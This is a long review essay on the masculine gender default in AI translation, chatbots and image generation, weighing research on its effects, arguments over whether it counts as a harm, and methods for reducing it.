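The experiment covered one translation system as it was in 2024 or earlier. Savoldi and colleagues left out ChatGPT and similar models because most people still used standard translation software at the time. Every sentence also contained at least one word that had to show gender, which is realistic for biographies and CVs. The hours per 250 sentences don't apply to ordinary documents such as a washing-machine manual, which have far fewer of these words.

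No one appears to have repeated the comparison with a language model. The nearest later study, *Faster, but not less demanding* (2025), is about non-binary people. Twelve language professionals either translated three English texts into German from scratch or corrected machine translations of them. Correcting was usually faster, but the participants found both tasks demanding.

The translation tests in the previous sections suggest what a repeat of the editing study might find. In 2026, GPT, Claude and Qwen models used gender cues about equally well for men and women, so the editing gap should be smaller where the source states the person's gender. The models still made most people masculine where the source didn't state their gender, and those sentences had the largest gaps in the editing study.

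Users can also avoid some of the work by telling a chatbot which gender to use, but only if they know there is a problem. Other software is slowly reducing the manual work. Michal Měchura, in the proceedings of the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies (GITT 2026)*, lists Google, Microsoft, DeepL, Amazon and Apple among the companies that now offer to rewrite a translation in another gender, but adds that translators still have to make such changes by hand in most programs for professional post-editing.

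### Job advertisements

In experiments with job advertisements, researchers have measured an effect on real applicants, but the ads came from employers, not from a language model. Gorny and colleagues changed titles such as *Entwickler* ("developer") to *Entwickler:in* and found that women's applications rose only in business and management, by about 2.4 per ad. That estimate is imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from almost zero to 4.7. They found no significant effect in marketing or IT, or across all 1,898 ads together.

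Gorny and colleagues explain the pattern by what applicants already believe. A gender-fair title can change a woman's opinion of an employer only if she is unsure what the workplace is like and finds the title credible. The results for IT jobs give some support for this. At companies outside the IT industry, the gender-fair title attracted about 1.9 more applications from women, an effect just short of statistical significance, while at IT companies it made no difference. They also surveyed 178 people with experience of hiring, who generally expected such titles to put men off, but this didn't happen in the experiment.

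Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2023), in *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments*, ran a larger test on a Latin American job site for the technology sector. For seven months in 2020, the site's staff rewrote a random half of all new ads in gender-neutral Spanish, for example by changing *ingeniero* ("engineer") to *ingeniera/o*. Across all 2,535 ads, the share of women among applicants did not change, and the estimate makes an average increase of more than about 1.3 percentage points unlikely.

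When only about a fifth of similar ads posted in the same week had neutral wording, however, a neutral ad raised the share of women by 3.7 points, from a base of 14.6 per cent. In a follow-up survey, women who worked in technology thought that companies with neutral ads were more likely to employ women and to offer a good work-life balance. The effect was larger if they had just seen an ad in the masculine. Del Carpio and Fujiwara conclude that applicants treat the wording as information about the employer, and that neutral wording becomes less informative as more employers adopt it.

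If that is right, these results don't transfer easily to ads written by a chatbot. A title chosen by software reveals little about the employer, and once applicants know this, they may stop drawing conclusions from it. If many employers used the same model, their ads would also look alike, and Del Carpio and Fujiwara found no effect when ads looked alike. But they caution that their experiment could not detect slower changes, such as girls growing up with different ideas about engineering.

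The other evidence is weaker or addresses a different question. Hetjens and Hartmann (2024), in *Effects of gender sensitive language in job listings*, found that on the German site StepStone, titles with the feminine ending *-in* correlated most strongly with the share of views by women. The titles weren't randomly assigned, so employers who use them may also differ in other ways that attract women. *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process* (2023) examines stereotypically masculine and feminine wording, not masculine generics.

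*Looking for a Handsome Carpenter! Debiasing GPT-3 Job Advertisements* (2022) used ads written by a model, but many of GPT-3's attempts were too poor to publish. One response to a prompt for a gender-neutral engineer ad read, in full, "This is a gender neutral job ad." Current models write usable ads, and researchers could easily randomise the ads' titles on a job site and count the applications.

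### Chatbots that address a woman as a man

In many languages, a chatbot can hardly address someone without choosing a gender for them. In French, for example, "Are you ready?" is *Êtes-vous prêt ?* to a man and *Êtes-vous prête ?* to a woman. No study seems to have measured how women react when a chatbot consistently addresses them in the masculine. Work such as *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025) tests safeguards against misgendering, but a drop in output errors doesn't measure how users are affected.

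Del Carpio and Fujiwara cite two studies of texts written by people. In a 1984 experiment, women remembered information better when the instructions referred to women, and in a 2023 study, gender-neutral wording improved women's results in university entrance exams. Both suggest that wording can affect how well a woman does a task, which would matter for a chatbot that teaches. But an exam paper addresses everyone, whereas a woman may take a chatbot's masculine *prêt* as a mistake about her. She might find that more annoying, or easier to dismiss as a software fault.

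The clearest report of a user reacting to a chatbot's grammatical gender involves the feminine. For *Designing Around Stigma*, Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026) built a WhatsApp chatbot on GPT-4o to answer questions about menstrual health, and 13 young women in Lahore used it for two weeks. Urdu verbs often show the speaker's gender. The researchers had not given the chatbot a gender, but it wrote the feminine *karungi* ("I will do") rather than the masculine *karunga*. One participant had hesitated to ask personal questions because she didn't know whether the chatbot was male or female. After she decided from its language that it was female, she felt comfortable asking them.

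GPT-4o chose the feminine without being told to, which is a counterexample to the masculine default. The choice may still reflect a stereotype, because the subject was menstruation and the chatbot had been instructed to be supportive. The reassurance also depended on the setting, since many women in Pakistan prefer a female gynaecologist, partly for religious reasons. In an earlier workshop, one woman had worried that a man might be behind Snapchat's chatbot. A masculine verb might therefore have discouraged questions about health.

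The evidence for an effect is one user's account in an interview, with no comparison group. Several other participants thought of the chatbot as a machine, a robot or an AI, and one pointed out that no human could type so fast. Grammatical gender evidently mattered much more to one user than to others.

### Images from masculine prompts

A reader may take *Geologen* ("geologists") as generic, but an image generator has to show particular people. In *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images*, Böckling, Marquenie and Siegert (2025) prompted two generators, DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1, for pictures of groups of people in 50 scientific and technical jobs and 20 social and educational ones. They used the German masculine, the German pair (*Geologen und Geologinnen*) and English, and counted the people in the images. The table gives the share of women.

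| Prompt | DALL-E 3, technical jobs | FLUX.1, technical jobs | DALL-E 3, social jobs | FLUX.1, social jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German masculine | 28% | 17% | 47% | 40% |
| German pair | 37% | 47% | 46% | 69% |
| English | 28% | 26% | 53% | 64% |

Prompts that named both genders produced more women than prompts in the masculine in three of the four columns. The comparison with English is more mixed. DALL-E 3 drew 28 per cent women in technical jobs whether the prompt was in English or in the German masculine, so the masculine noun can't explain why there were so few. The clearest sign that the masculine itself has an effect is in FLUX.1's social jobs, where it produced 24 percentage points fewer women than English did. Each prompt produced only one image of several people, who are not independent of each other, so the differences are less certain than they would be if each person had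 been drawn separately.

In *Beyond Content*, Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025) tried to separate grammatical gender from stereotype by using nouns in which the two conflict. *Der Wildfang* ("tomboy"), for example, is masculine in German, and *une sentinelle* ("guard") is feminine in French. They generated 28,800 images with three models. The share of men rose from 22 per cent with English prompts to 73 per cent with masculine nouns. Feminine nouns raised the share of women only from 28 to 38 per cent.

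The masculine seems to have had a far stronger influence than the feminine. But these unusual nouns have no counterpart in the other gender, so the figures don't apply directly to words like *Arzt* and *Ärztin*. Some of them, such as the French *commérage* ("gossip"), don't name a person. The articles and participles in the prompts also changed to match the noun, which gave the generators several cues at once.

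Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, tested five generators in nine languages and evaluated more than 1.8 million images. In one example, the German *Doktor* and the English "doctor" produced portraits that were almost identical except for the person's apparent gender. Their main score is the average distance of each prompt's results from an even split between men and women. It measures the size of the imbalance but not its direction, so 80 per cent men and 80 per cent women both score 0.3.

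All three studies measured the images themselves and did not test their effect on viewers. Böckling and colleagues cite a 2024 study led by Guilbeault as evidence that online images can strengthen gender bias more than text does. An effect on viewers is therefore plausible, but testing this with generated images would require showing people the results of a masculine prompt and a paired prompt, then comparing their beliefs about the job.

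### Generated text as training data

The masculine default might also affect people who never use a given model, if its output becomes training text for the next one. *ConGA* raises this possibility for translations and warns that the imbalance could grow over time. This is an inference, because the study examined two existing models and did not train new ones on their output.

Reuse alone would not increase the imbalance. Suppose that 70 per cent of the gendered forms in human writing are masculine, and that a model reproduces this share exactly. Adding its output to the training text changes nothing. Now suppose that the model exaggerates and produces 85 per cent masculine forms, and that its output makes up 30 per cent of the next model's training text. The new masculine share is

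0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 85 = 74.5 per cent.

If each later model also adds 15 percentage points to the masculine share of its training text, that share levels off at about 76 per cent, because people still write most of the text. It would rise further only if generated text made up a growing part of the training text or if people began to copy the models' usage.

Whether recycled text increases or reduces a masculine skew can also depend on the kind of text. Later training made OLMo 3 write about female workers more often, so recycled stories about occupations might reduce the skew. Recycled translations are more likely to increase it, because current systems default to the masculine.

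## Whether the masculine default counts as a harm

Editing times and reader experiments can't settle by themselves whether the masculine default is a harm, because the answer also depends on what one means by a harm. Many papers pass over the question in a sentence. *From 'Showgirls' to 'Performers'*, for example, expects models to favour masculine expressions over neutral ones, "creating a representational harm for people of non-masculine gender". Written out in full, the argument has at least four premises:

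1. Language models produce masculine forms when nothing in the input calls for them.
2. Readers take these forms to mean men more often than the text intends.
3. This makes women and non-binary people less visible, or the models serve them worse.
4. Models write so much that the effect matters morally, even if each instance is small.

If all four hold, the default is a harm and developers have a reason to reduce it.

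Researchers have repeatedly tested the first premise. It holds for translation, for French answers and for stories about animals, but not for English stories about workers, where several models write mostly about women.

They have measured the second premise too, but with text that people wrote and mostly with nouns for professions, whereas models use other nouns more often. In the French answers that Doyen and Todirascu collected for prompts without masculine generics, the most frequent generics were *professionnel*, *utilisateur* ("user"), *ami* ("friend") and *habitant* ("resident"), while *médecin* ("doctor") came fourteenth. Readers may have a weaker male bias for residents than for doctors. In the 2012 study that the Worldcrunch article cites, German speakers understood nouns for roles such as pupils or inhabitants as gender-neutral 99 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent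 for careers such as doctor or politician.

The third premise joins a claim about worse service and a claim about visibility with an "or". Timed editing supports the claim about service, while the claim about visibility usually rests on the second premise. *GeNRe* (2025), which describes a system for rewriting French with collective nouns, argues that masculine generics help make women invisible and cites reader experiments as evidence. Those experiments show whom people think of during a short task, which falls far short of showing that women are invisible in society. Hardly any evidence supports either claim for non-binary people. More visibility isn't always an improvement, either. Mickel and colleagues caution that models that describe more women may also spread more biased descriptions of them.

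The fourth premise is an assumption, partly factual and partly moral. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, give the best reason to accept it. They argue that a tiny effect on one person's likelihood of applying for a job may not need a response, but the same effect across a whole group may call for a large one. Their argument holds only if the effects add up. French readers have seen the generic masculine since childhood, so another thousand instances may do little to change how they think.

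### Stating who suffers and how

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found that many did not explain what was wrong with the behaviour they measured. About a third had no apparent moral motivation and often focused on how well the system performed. For example, Saunders and Byrne wrote in their paper on translation that an excess of some gendered forms in the training data leads to identifiable errors. A fifth of the 146 papers gave allocative harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

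Blodgett and colleagues ask anyone who claims to have found bias to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. For the masculine default, the answers vary so much that it is better to treat the claim of harm as several separate claims.

| What the model does | Who might suffer | How | Evidence of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes *les utilisateurs* in a French answer | Women and non-binary people as groups | Readers think of men first | Experiments with text by people, none with chatbot answers |
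| Translates a woman's biography in the masculine | The woman or her translator | Extra time or money | Timed editing |
| Asks a woman whether she is *prêt* ("ready", masculine) | The user | Annoyance, or a feeling that the service is meant for men | Almost none |
| Makes nearly every animal in a story male | Children who read it | Fewer female characters | Counts of characters, no study of children |

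Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, gives the kind of statement that Blodgett and colleagues want. The study tests decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each of a fixed set of options so that other software can act on the top answer. When there is no cue, Havinga counts a preference for either gender as bias. Two of the six models, when forced to guess who had written a child's sentence, chose "girl" more than 80 per cent of the time, and Havinga classes this as a representational harm to boys.

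*Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020), by contrast, holds that biased language harms those outside the most powerful social group. On that view, a default to "he" harms girls but a default to "girl" doesn't harm boys. Models that make most chefs women in English stories are biased by Havinga's definition, but may be harmless, or even helpful, by this one. Stating the harm explicitly doesn't settle the dispute, but it does make clear that the dispute is about power rather than the numbers.

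### Whether a harm needs an effect on anyone

Some definitions depend only on the output. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as representational harm whenever a model propagates negative or skewed representations of a group, including by erasing it. By that definition, a skew towards masculine forms could be enough to count as harm, and the argument wouldn't need its second premise. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), a study of software that labels images, emphasizes the audience more, saying that outputs can change what people believe about a group and therefore the group's standing in society.

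Chien and Danks go further and argue that skewed output is only a sign of harm. The harm itself is a change in someone's attention, beliefs or feelings that may leave them worse off. Suppose a bank's software labels an applicant a credit risk but still approves the loan. The applicant has lost no money, but if the label is wrong and leads them to think less of themselves, it has caused a representational harm. Chien and Danks also asked ChatGPT for famous soccer stars, and the first three it named were Lionel Messi, Cristiano Ronaldo and Neymar. They think such answers could cause representational harm, depending on the user, but arguably no direct allocative harm, because the answers are informative even if biased.

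This account makes the second premise essential for masculine generics. The reader experiments show a change in attention, since people name fewer women after reading the masculine form, but they don't show that this change left anybody worse off, which Chien and Danks also require.

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, try to separate what a system does from the effects of doing it. Speech act theory distinguishes the words of an utterance, what the speaker does by uttering them, and the effects in the world. For example, "Can you pass the salt?" is a string of words, a request, and the reason someone passes the salt. Corvi and colleagues treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as things a system does, and the harm as their effect of entrenching a social hierarchy. They hold that this entrenchment happens as soon as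 the system produces the output. Changes in people's beliefs may follow at once or later.

If reproducing a hierarchy in text already entrenches it, the harm is very easy to establish, because no reader experiment could show that an output was harmless. The dispute is then over whether *les utilisateurs* reproduces a hierarchy at all. Corvi and colleagues define erasure as presenting a hierarchy as simpler than it is, or its groups as more alike than they are. The masculine plural does treat women and men alike, but so does the neutral *personnes*, which few people would call erasure. The definition doesn't mention the difference between the two, which is that the masculine plural is also the word for a group of men only. The framework is also limited to single utterances, whereas a default shows up only over many outputs.

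Blodgett and colleagues call representational harms "harmful in their own right", meaning that they matter even if nobody loses a job or a loan as a result. Their reason is that language helps to maintain social hierarchies, which is still a claim about effects, though slow ones that are hard to trace to a particular text.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "harm". In *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) draw on the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between a harm, which is a setback to someone's interests, and a wrong, which is unjust treatment. Either can occur without the other. If a company's software rejects a qualified applicant because of the group they belong to, and the applicant happily takes a job elsewhere, the company has wronged the applicant but may not have harmed them. An employee who loses a job in a justified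 round of layoffs is harmed but not wronged. Feinberg also distinguishes harms from hurts and offences, which are unpleasant but don't set back any interest.

A chatbot that addresses a woman as a man could hurt, harm or wrong her. It hurts her if she winces and carries on, and harms her if she gives up on a tutoring program she needed. She may be wronged even if she doesn't mind, provided she had a claim to correct treatment and the developer knowingly ignored it. So even if the default isn't a harm in Feinberg's sense, it may still be unjust.

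### The case from correct usage

The French and Spanish language academies defend the generic masculine as correct grammar. According to the Académie française's *La féminisation des noms de métiers, fonctions, grades ou titres* (2014), French has only two genders, so one of them had to serve as the generic for both sexes, and the masculine took that role through inheritance from Latin. The Académie quotes a declaration that Georges Dumézil and Claude Lévi-Strauss drafted for it in 1984. They argued that contrasting the sexes is only a minor function of grammatical gender, and that deliberately changing one part of the system could have unforeseen effects on the rest. They concluded that changes should come from usage, not from governments.

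*Nota de la Real Academia Española* (2024), from Spain's language academy (RAE), responds to guidelines on non-sexist language for the administration of the Spanish parliament. The guidelines recommend replacing *los usuarios* ("the users") with *las personas usuarias*, which the RAE considers very forced. They also advise against *unos dos mil asistentes* ("some two thousand attendees") because *unos* is masculine, but by implication accept *unos dos mil euros*.

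The RAE's main argument is that if such phrases are sexist, then so are the everyday language of most Spanish speakers, most literature, science and journalism, and the speech of members of parliament when they leave the podium. Objecting to the phrases only in official documents would imply either that they stop being sexist elsewhere or that everyone but officials may be sexist. The RAE shares the aim of equality but expects it to come from laws and education. It adds that societies whose languages treat gender differently aren't necessarily more democratic. The Worldcrunch article makes a similar point about Germany, where women's rights have advanced greatly while the generic masculine remained in general use.

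These are good arguments against accusing people of sexism for writing *los usuarios*. They are weaker against the four premises, because a correct form can still lead readers to think of men. The RAE says only that the masculine is inclusive in a great many contexts, and concedes that there are exceptions. The linguist de Miguel (2023) gives those exceptions more weight and argues that the so-called generic doesn't always include women. We need experiments, rather than grammar, to find out how often readers leave women out.

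Feinberg's distinction also helps with the RAE's dilemma, because one can call the result of a convention harmful without calling the speakers sexist. Millions of people can follow a convention innocently and still contribute together to a small harm, just as drivers contribute to smog without wronging each passer-by.

The comparison between countries shows that grammar doesn't decide how equal a society is. Laws, wealth and religion also differ between countries, so the comparison can't rule out that grammar has some effect. But it counts against the fourth premise. If legislation and schooling matter far more, as the RAE believes, the wording of chatbot answers may deserve little attention even if its effect is real.

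The academies also limit their own defence. The Académie says that feminine names for occupations arise naturally from usage, and it does not object to feminine titles in everyday life for individuals who ask for them. The generic rule does not justify a translation that calls a woman *il dottore* when the source says "she", or a chatbot that calls a woman *prêt* after she has mentioned her gender.

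### The comparison with human writers

Models learned the default from people, and in French they use masculine generics about as often as the volunteers researchers compared them with. Guilbeault and Desikan analysed experiments in which people and language models gave three free associations to a word. People and models both gave more masculine responses to abstract words than to concrete ones, although the task didn't mention gender. Liu and colleagues also find the asymmetry in novels, where the masculine becomes neutral by standing for people in general and the feminine becomes neutral by standing for a type.

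Feinberg's account of harm strengthens this objection, because it defines being harmed as being worse off than one would otherwise have been. If a person would have written *les utilisateurs* in the same place, nobody is worse off because a model wrote it.

The factual claim isn't true in every case. In the animal stories, for example, models included far fewer female characters than people did. A human translator can also ask who a biography is about, but translation software seldom does.

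When a model's behaviour matches people's, the match explains the behaviour but doesn't justify it. Havinga discusses a similar case, in which all six decision models rated violence for the greater good as more acceptable against a man than against a woman. People show a similar asymmetry, but Havinga still counts it as a bias, on the principle that the victim's gender shouldn't matter, and acknowledges that this is a moral position that data can't settle.

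The comparative account of harm also has problems. Diberardino and colleagues point out that it does not count a harm that prevents a greater one. The result also depends on whether a developer compares the model with a human writer or with the same model after a change in its training. By the second comparison, users may well be worse off. A developer, unlike an individual writer, can change the wording of millions of answers at once. Diberardino and colleagues say that designers should avoid wrongful harms first and then foreseeable systematic harms, and after a decade of studies developers can hardly call the masculine default unforeseeable.

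Still, where the rates match, critics can say that models continue an old habit, but that evidence doesn't support the common complaint that models have made it worse.

### What a faithful translator owes the reader

When an English text leaves a doctor's gender open, the Italian convention is to use the masculine, and *la dottoressa* would specify that the doctor is a woman, which the English doesn't. Writing both forms would make the text longer and might suggest a view about language that the original author doesn't hold. On this argument, a system that writes *il dottore* every time is translating correctly, and a critic who wants half of the doctors to be women is asking it to invent information.

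For a single sentence without cues, the critics mostly agree. Manna and colleagues write that there is "no notion of correctness" in such cases. *ConGA* interprets the same pattern more harshly, saying that models make too little use of contextual cues and "actively apply a masculine-centric heuristic". The criticism about cues is odd, because the study defines these cases as having none. The second criticism describes the behaviour accurately, but a defender of the convention could accept it, since the convention is to use the masculine when there are no cues.

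The defence works best for statements about no particular person, such as "A doctor must keep records." It is much weaker for "The doctor arrived late", which is about one person. Readers of *Il dottore è arrivato in ritardo* will normally conclude that this doctor is a man, so the masculine adds information just as the feminine would. The most faithful option is then to use a neutral noun, if there is one, or to ask the user.

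### Whether any wording is neutral

Gender-fair forms divide people politically. In 2017 the Académie française unanimously declared that inclusive writing had put French in "péril mortel" ("mortal danger"). Balnat, in *Geschlechtergerechte Sprache im Land der Académie française*, explains that the Académie feared for the unity of the language. In *Écriture inclusive au Conseil de l'Europe* (2023), a written question in the Assemblée nationale, the deputy Marie-France Lorho quotes that declaration to challenge the Council of Europe's use of inclusive writing. She also cites a 2021 circular in which the French education minister banned it. For Catalan, Cuenca Ordinyana (2026) observes in *El llenguatge no sexista* that arguments on the subject can be more visceral than rational.

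A company that made its chatbot write *étudiant·es* for everyone would therefore be taking a side, and doing so in the writing of users who may strongly disagree. The fourth premise is that scale turns a small bias into a moral problem. If so, scale also makes it more serious for one company to promote a contested spelling.

The usual reply is that choosing the masculine also takes a side. Blodgett and colleagues say that beliefs about which ways of speaking are "standard, ordinary, or unmarked" help sustain social hierarchies. The history of French gives this view some support, since grammarians promoted the masculine partly because they thought men were nobler. Balnat notes that French children still learn the rule as *le masculin l'emporte sur le féminin* ("the masculine prevails over the feminine"). But if no wording is neutral, a developer needs a reason other than neutrality to choose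 one, and the reader experiments are a better reason than the history.

There are also alternatives to the masculine default besides forms with dots or stars. The Académie royale de langue et de littérature françaises de Belgique opposes forms such as *tou·te·s*, which it says interrupt reading, but it points to many other means, including nouns that have one form for both genders. Official policy differs between French-speaking countries, so a model can't follow a single standard. *Politique de féminisation et de non-discrimination des genres en Belgique francophone*, for example, describes a 1993 Belgian decree that promoted feminine forms for women in particular jobs and offices.

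Neutral wording is harder to find in some languages. According to *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, a fully neutral Polish would be largely unnatural, so a Polish writer who wants to avoid the masculine generally has to name both genders. In Spain, the RAE objects even to *las personas usuarias*, which is grammatically correct. The political objection is therefore much stronger against new spellings than against ordinary words such as French *personne* or *bénévole* ("volunteer"), which most readers would never notice.

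### Two cases that can come apart

The numbered argument combines a representational case with an allocative one. The allocative case is shorter:

1. When a text is about a woman, translation software more often produces a gender that someone has to correct.
2. Correcting it takes time or money.
3. The cost falls on women or on the people who translate for them.
4. A service shouldn't cost more because of the gender of the person it concerns.

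None of the premises concerns what a reader imagines. Savoldi and colleagues measured the first two. The third depends on who does the correcting and how agencies pay, and the fourth is a moral premise that few people dispute.

A person can therefore reject the representational case and accept this one. Imagine a Spanish editor who agrees entirely with the RAE and thinks that *los usuarios* includes women, that the effects found in the reader experiments are exaggerated, and that equality depends on laws. She runs her own biography through a translator and spends an afternoon changing *doctor* to *doctora* and correcting the adjectives. She can consistently call this an unfair burden, because accepting the generic masculine does not commit her to calling a particular woman *el doctor*.

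A masculine default can also raise a representational complaint without an allocative one. A French answer about medicines that uses the masculine *les patients* gives every reader the same advice, but someone could still object to it if they believe that such wording gradually makes women seem less typical as people.

Authors often link representational harm to allocative harm by predicting that biased wording will eventually keep women out of jobs. Blodgett and colleagues found that 16 per cent of the papers they surveyed named an immediate representational harm alongside a more distant allocative one, which the authors often hadn't measured. There is now some evidence of such a link for job titles, but it covers only some fields and concerns employers' advertisements.

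The two harms can fall on different people. In Havinga's tests, five of six decision models were slightly more likely to give women than men a favourable answer on matters such as loans and visas. The average difference was at most 1.5 percentage points, and changing "man" to "woman" altered between 1 and 3.5 per cent of the top answers. If software acted on these answers, the allocative harm would fall on men, even if it also wrote to customers in the generic masculine.

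## Ways to change the default and their side effects

Developers can try to change the masculine default by altering the text a model learns from, the instructions it gets with each request, or its output. Methods of each kind have improved some score, but the scores differ so much between studies that nobody can yet rank the methods. Most studies also measured only some of the possible side effects on accuracy, fluency or length.

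### Retraining on gender-fair text

*From 'Showgirls' to 'Performers'* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers paired 692 gendered English words with neutral replacements. They applied the replacements to about half a million tokens of news, encyclopedia and web text, and used a second program to change *he* and *she* to singular *they*. For example, "He told newsmen at the scene" became "They told reporters at the scene". The researchers then trained three small models further on the edited text.

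Replacing *newsmen* with *reporters* loses no information here, but using *they* does, because the original sentence was about one man and the new one could be about several people.

One test measured how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its counterpart, with 50 per cent as the ideal. RoBERTa's score fell from 60 to 49 per cent in its best setting, and the other two models also improved. But on another test, built from Reddit comments, Phi-1.5's gender bias increased in every setting. Both tests measure stereotypes, so neither shows whether training on the new text made the models write *he* or *chairman* less often, as it should have. The researchers didn't check whether the models got worse at other tasks, and they warn that automatic replacement may have produced some ungrammatical sentences.

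Instruction tuning on ordinary translation tasks weakened the masculine default in TowerInstruct as a by-product. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* makes this the aim, for Polish. Human editors rewrote texts in standard Polish so that both genders appeared, and the researchers trained seven models on more than 23,000 of these pairs. One of their examples is a sentence about Oscar winners on the red carpet:

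Input: *Tegoroczni laureaci Oscarów pozowali na czerwonym dywanie.*

Output: *Tegoroczn\*i/e laurea\*ci/tki Oscarów pozowa\*li/ły na czerwonym dywanie.*

The adjective, noun and verb all had to change. The short version still has seven words, but three of them are now hard to read aloud. Writing out both forms in full takes twelve words.

The table gives the results for the best model, Bielik-11B, on this kind of editing. Unnecessary or wrong changes lower precision, and missed changes lower recall. The "long instructions" explain in English which inclusive forms suit each kind of text.

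| Version of Bielik-11B | Precision | Recall | F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 39.1 |
| Before tuning, with long instructions | 1.6 | 13.6 | 2.9 | 55.8 |
| After tuning | 63.9 | 56.3 | 59.9 | 95.2 |
| After tuning, with long instructions | 52.3 | 51.6 | 51.9 | 94.8 |

Tuning helped enormously, and instructions alone barely helped at all. The tuned model still missed about 44 per cent of the changes it should have made. Its high BLEU score means that it left the rest of the text alone, whereas the untuned model rewrote much of it. (Most words needed no change, so a model that returned the text untouched would also have scored well on BLEU.)

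Translation from English into Polish got worse as measured by chrF, which compares short runs of characters with a reference translation. The score fell from 72 to 55 when the request was in Polish and from 65 to 56 when it was in English. BLEU, another measure, fell with Polish requests but rose with English ones. The researchers attribute the decline to the small number of translation examples, 1,728 for both directions together. Translation into English improved. The researchers did not test fluency or coherence.

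The requests in the editing test also asked for inclusive text outright, with wording such as "Transform the text to its inclusive version", so the model learned to edit on request. The researchers describe inclusivity as an inherent feature of the tuned models, but to show that, they would need to test the models on ordinary questions that don't mention gender, like the ones Doyen and Todirascu used in French.

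### Telling the model how to write

A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer gives a model before the user's request. It's much cheaper than retraining, and a company can change it in an afternoon. Schmidt and Hess used one in German to instruct Mistral 7B to avoid the generic masculine and prefer nouns made from participles. An answer that would have used *Mitarbeiter* ("employees", masculine) should instead use *Mitarbeitende*, which is neutral in the plural. If an answer needed first names, the model had to use as many female as male ones.

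The test used 50 situations, each in a masculine, a feminine and a neutral version. An English equivalent would be asking about the daily tasks of an actor, an actress and a performer. The share of answers with neutral or inclusive wording rose from 12 to 42 per cent, while the share that matched the gender in the prompt fell from 47 to 24 per cent.

Schmidt and Hess expected this trade-off, and some of it results from the test's design. Only a third of the prompts are neutral, so a model that answered everything in neutral wording would match the prompt 33 per cent of the time. Whether the fall is a loss depends on which matches disappeared, and the published figure doesn't separate them. The instruction has worked if a user asks about an *actor* and gets an answer about *performers*, but if the user asked about an *actress*, the same answer removes their reference to a woman.

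The neutrality score has a similar problem, because it counts *Lehrkraft* ("teacher", neutral) and *Lehrer\*innen* (which names women) as equal successes. The figures, which Schmidt and Hess present as an illustration, come from a single run on one small model and include no measure of fluency or length. Even with the instruction, more than half of the answers were neither neutral nor inclusive.

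### Rewriting the output

Another program can correct a text after the model has written it, which leaves the model alone and works for text by people too. *GeNRe* does this for French with collective nouns, whose gender doesn't depend on who is in the group:

Input: *Les lecteurs assidus financent le journal chaque mois.* ("Avid readers fund the newspaper every month.")

Output: *Le lectorat assidu finance le journal chaque mois.* ("The avid readership funds the newspaper every month.")

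The sentence still has eight words and no unusual spelling. The program has to find every word that depends on the noun and make it singular, and most of the simple errors occur in this step.

The researchers tested the system on 500 sentences, using the word error rate. This is the number of words one would have to insert, delete or replace to match a human rewrite, divided by the number of words in that rewrite. It was 12.5 per cent for the original sentences and about 4 per cent after rule-based rewriting. When Claude 3 Opus, a language model from 2024, had to find the collective nouns itself, its error rate was 12.3 per cent, barely better than no rewriting. When the prompt supplied the right noun, the rate fell to 4.5 per cent, which shows that the model could handle the grammar once it had the noun.

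Some errors changed the meaning. In a sentence about a king who owed money *aux marchands* ("to the merchants") of Lübeck, Claude changed the phrase to *au négoce* ("to the trade"). In another sentence, the rules replaced the soldiers who had destroyed an armoured vehicle with the army. That may matter a good deal in a news report, because it could shift responsibility from a few soldiers to the whole army.

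The test also doesn't show how much of the masculine default such a system would remove, since every test sentence contained a noun from the system's dictionary. The dictionary has 315 entries, and 164 of them are for speakers of particular languages, such as *anglophonie*. Doyen and Todirascu's later list of possible masculine generics is about sixteen times as long. Collective nouns also can't replace a masculine noun that refers to one unknown person.

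Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian*, found that general language models with public weights rewrote Italian text in gender-neutral language better than the only system built for the task. Smaller models that the researchers trained matched or beat the best of the general ones. In choosing training examples, they too reported a trade-off between making the output neutral and keeping the original meaning.

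Giving a noun a new gender-neutral ending avoids having to find a neutral noun. *GFG -- Gender-Fair Generation* (2024), a set of tests for models in Italian, includes rewriting *il professore* ("the professor", masculine) as *lə professorə*, with a schwa in place of the gendered vowel. This hardly changes the length and keeps the meaning, but ordinary Italian has no such ending, and many readers will object to it.

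Models have similar trouble writing neutrally in the first place. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Negri and colleagues, 2025) tested translation from English into Spanish, German, Italian and Greek. The models could recognise when a neutral translation was appropriate but could not produce one consistently.

### Showing feminine and masculine versions

Translation software can also leave the choice to the user, but this is harder when a sentence mentions several people. In "The secretary was angry with the boss," either person could be a man or a woman, so Spanish has four correct translations. With *n* such people, there are 2ⁿ. Earlier systems offered only two versions, one with everybody masculine and one with everybody feminine.

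In *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, researchers at Apple and the University of Southern California avoid writing out every version. Their model produces one translation with a slot wherever gender matters:

(*El secretario* / *La secretaria*) *estaba* (*enojado* / *enojada*) *con* (*el jefe* / *la jefa*).

The model also links each slot to a person. The first two belong to the secretary and the third to the boss, so if a user chooses to make the secretary a woman, the adjective automatically becomes *enojada*. When the English already specifies the gender, as in "She is a boss", the model should offer no choice.

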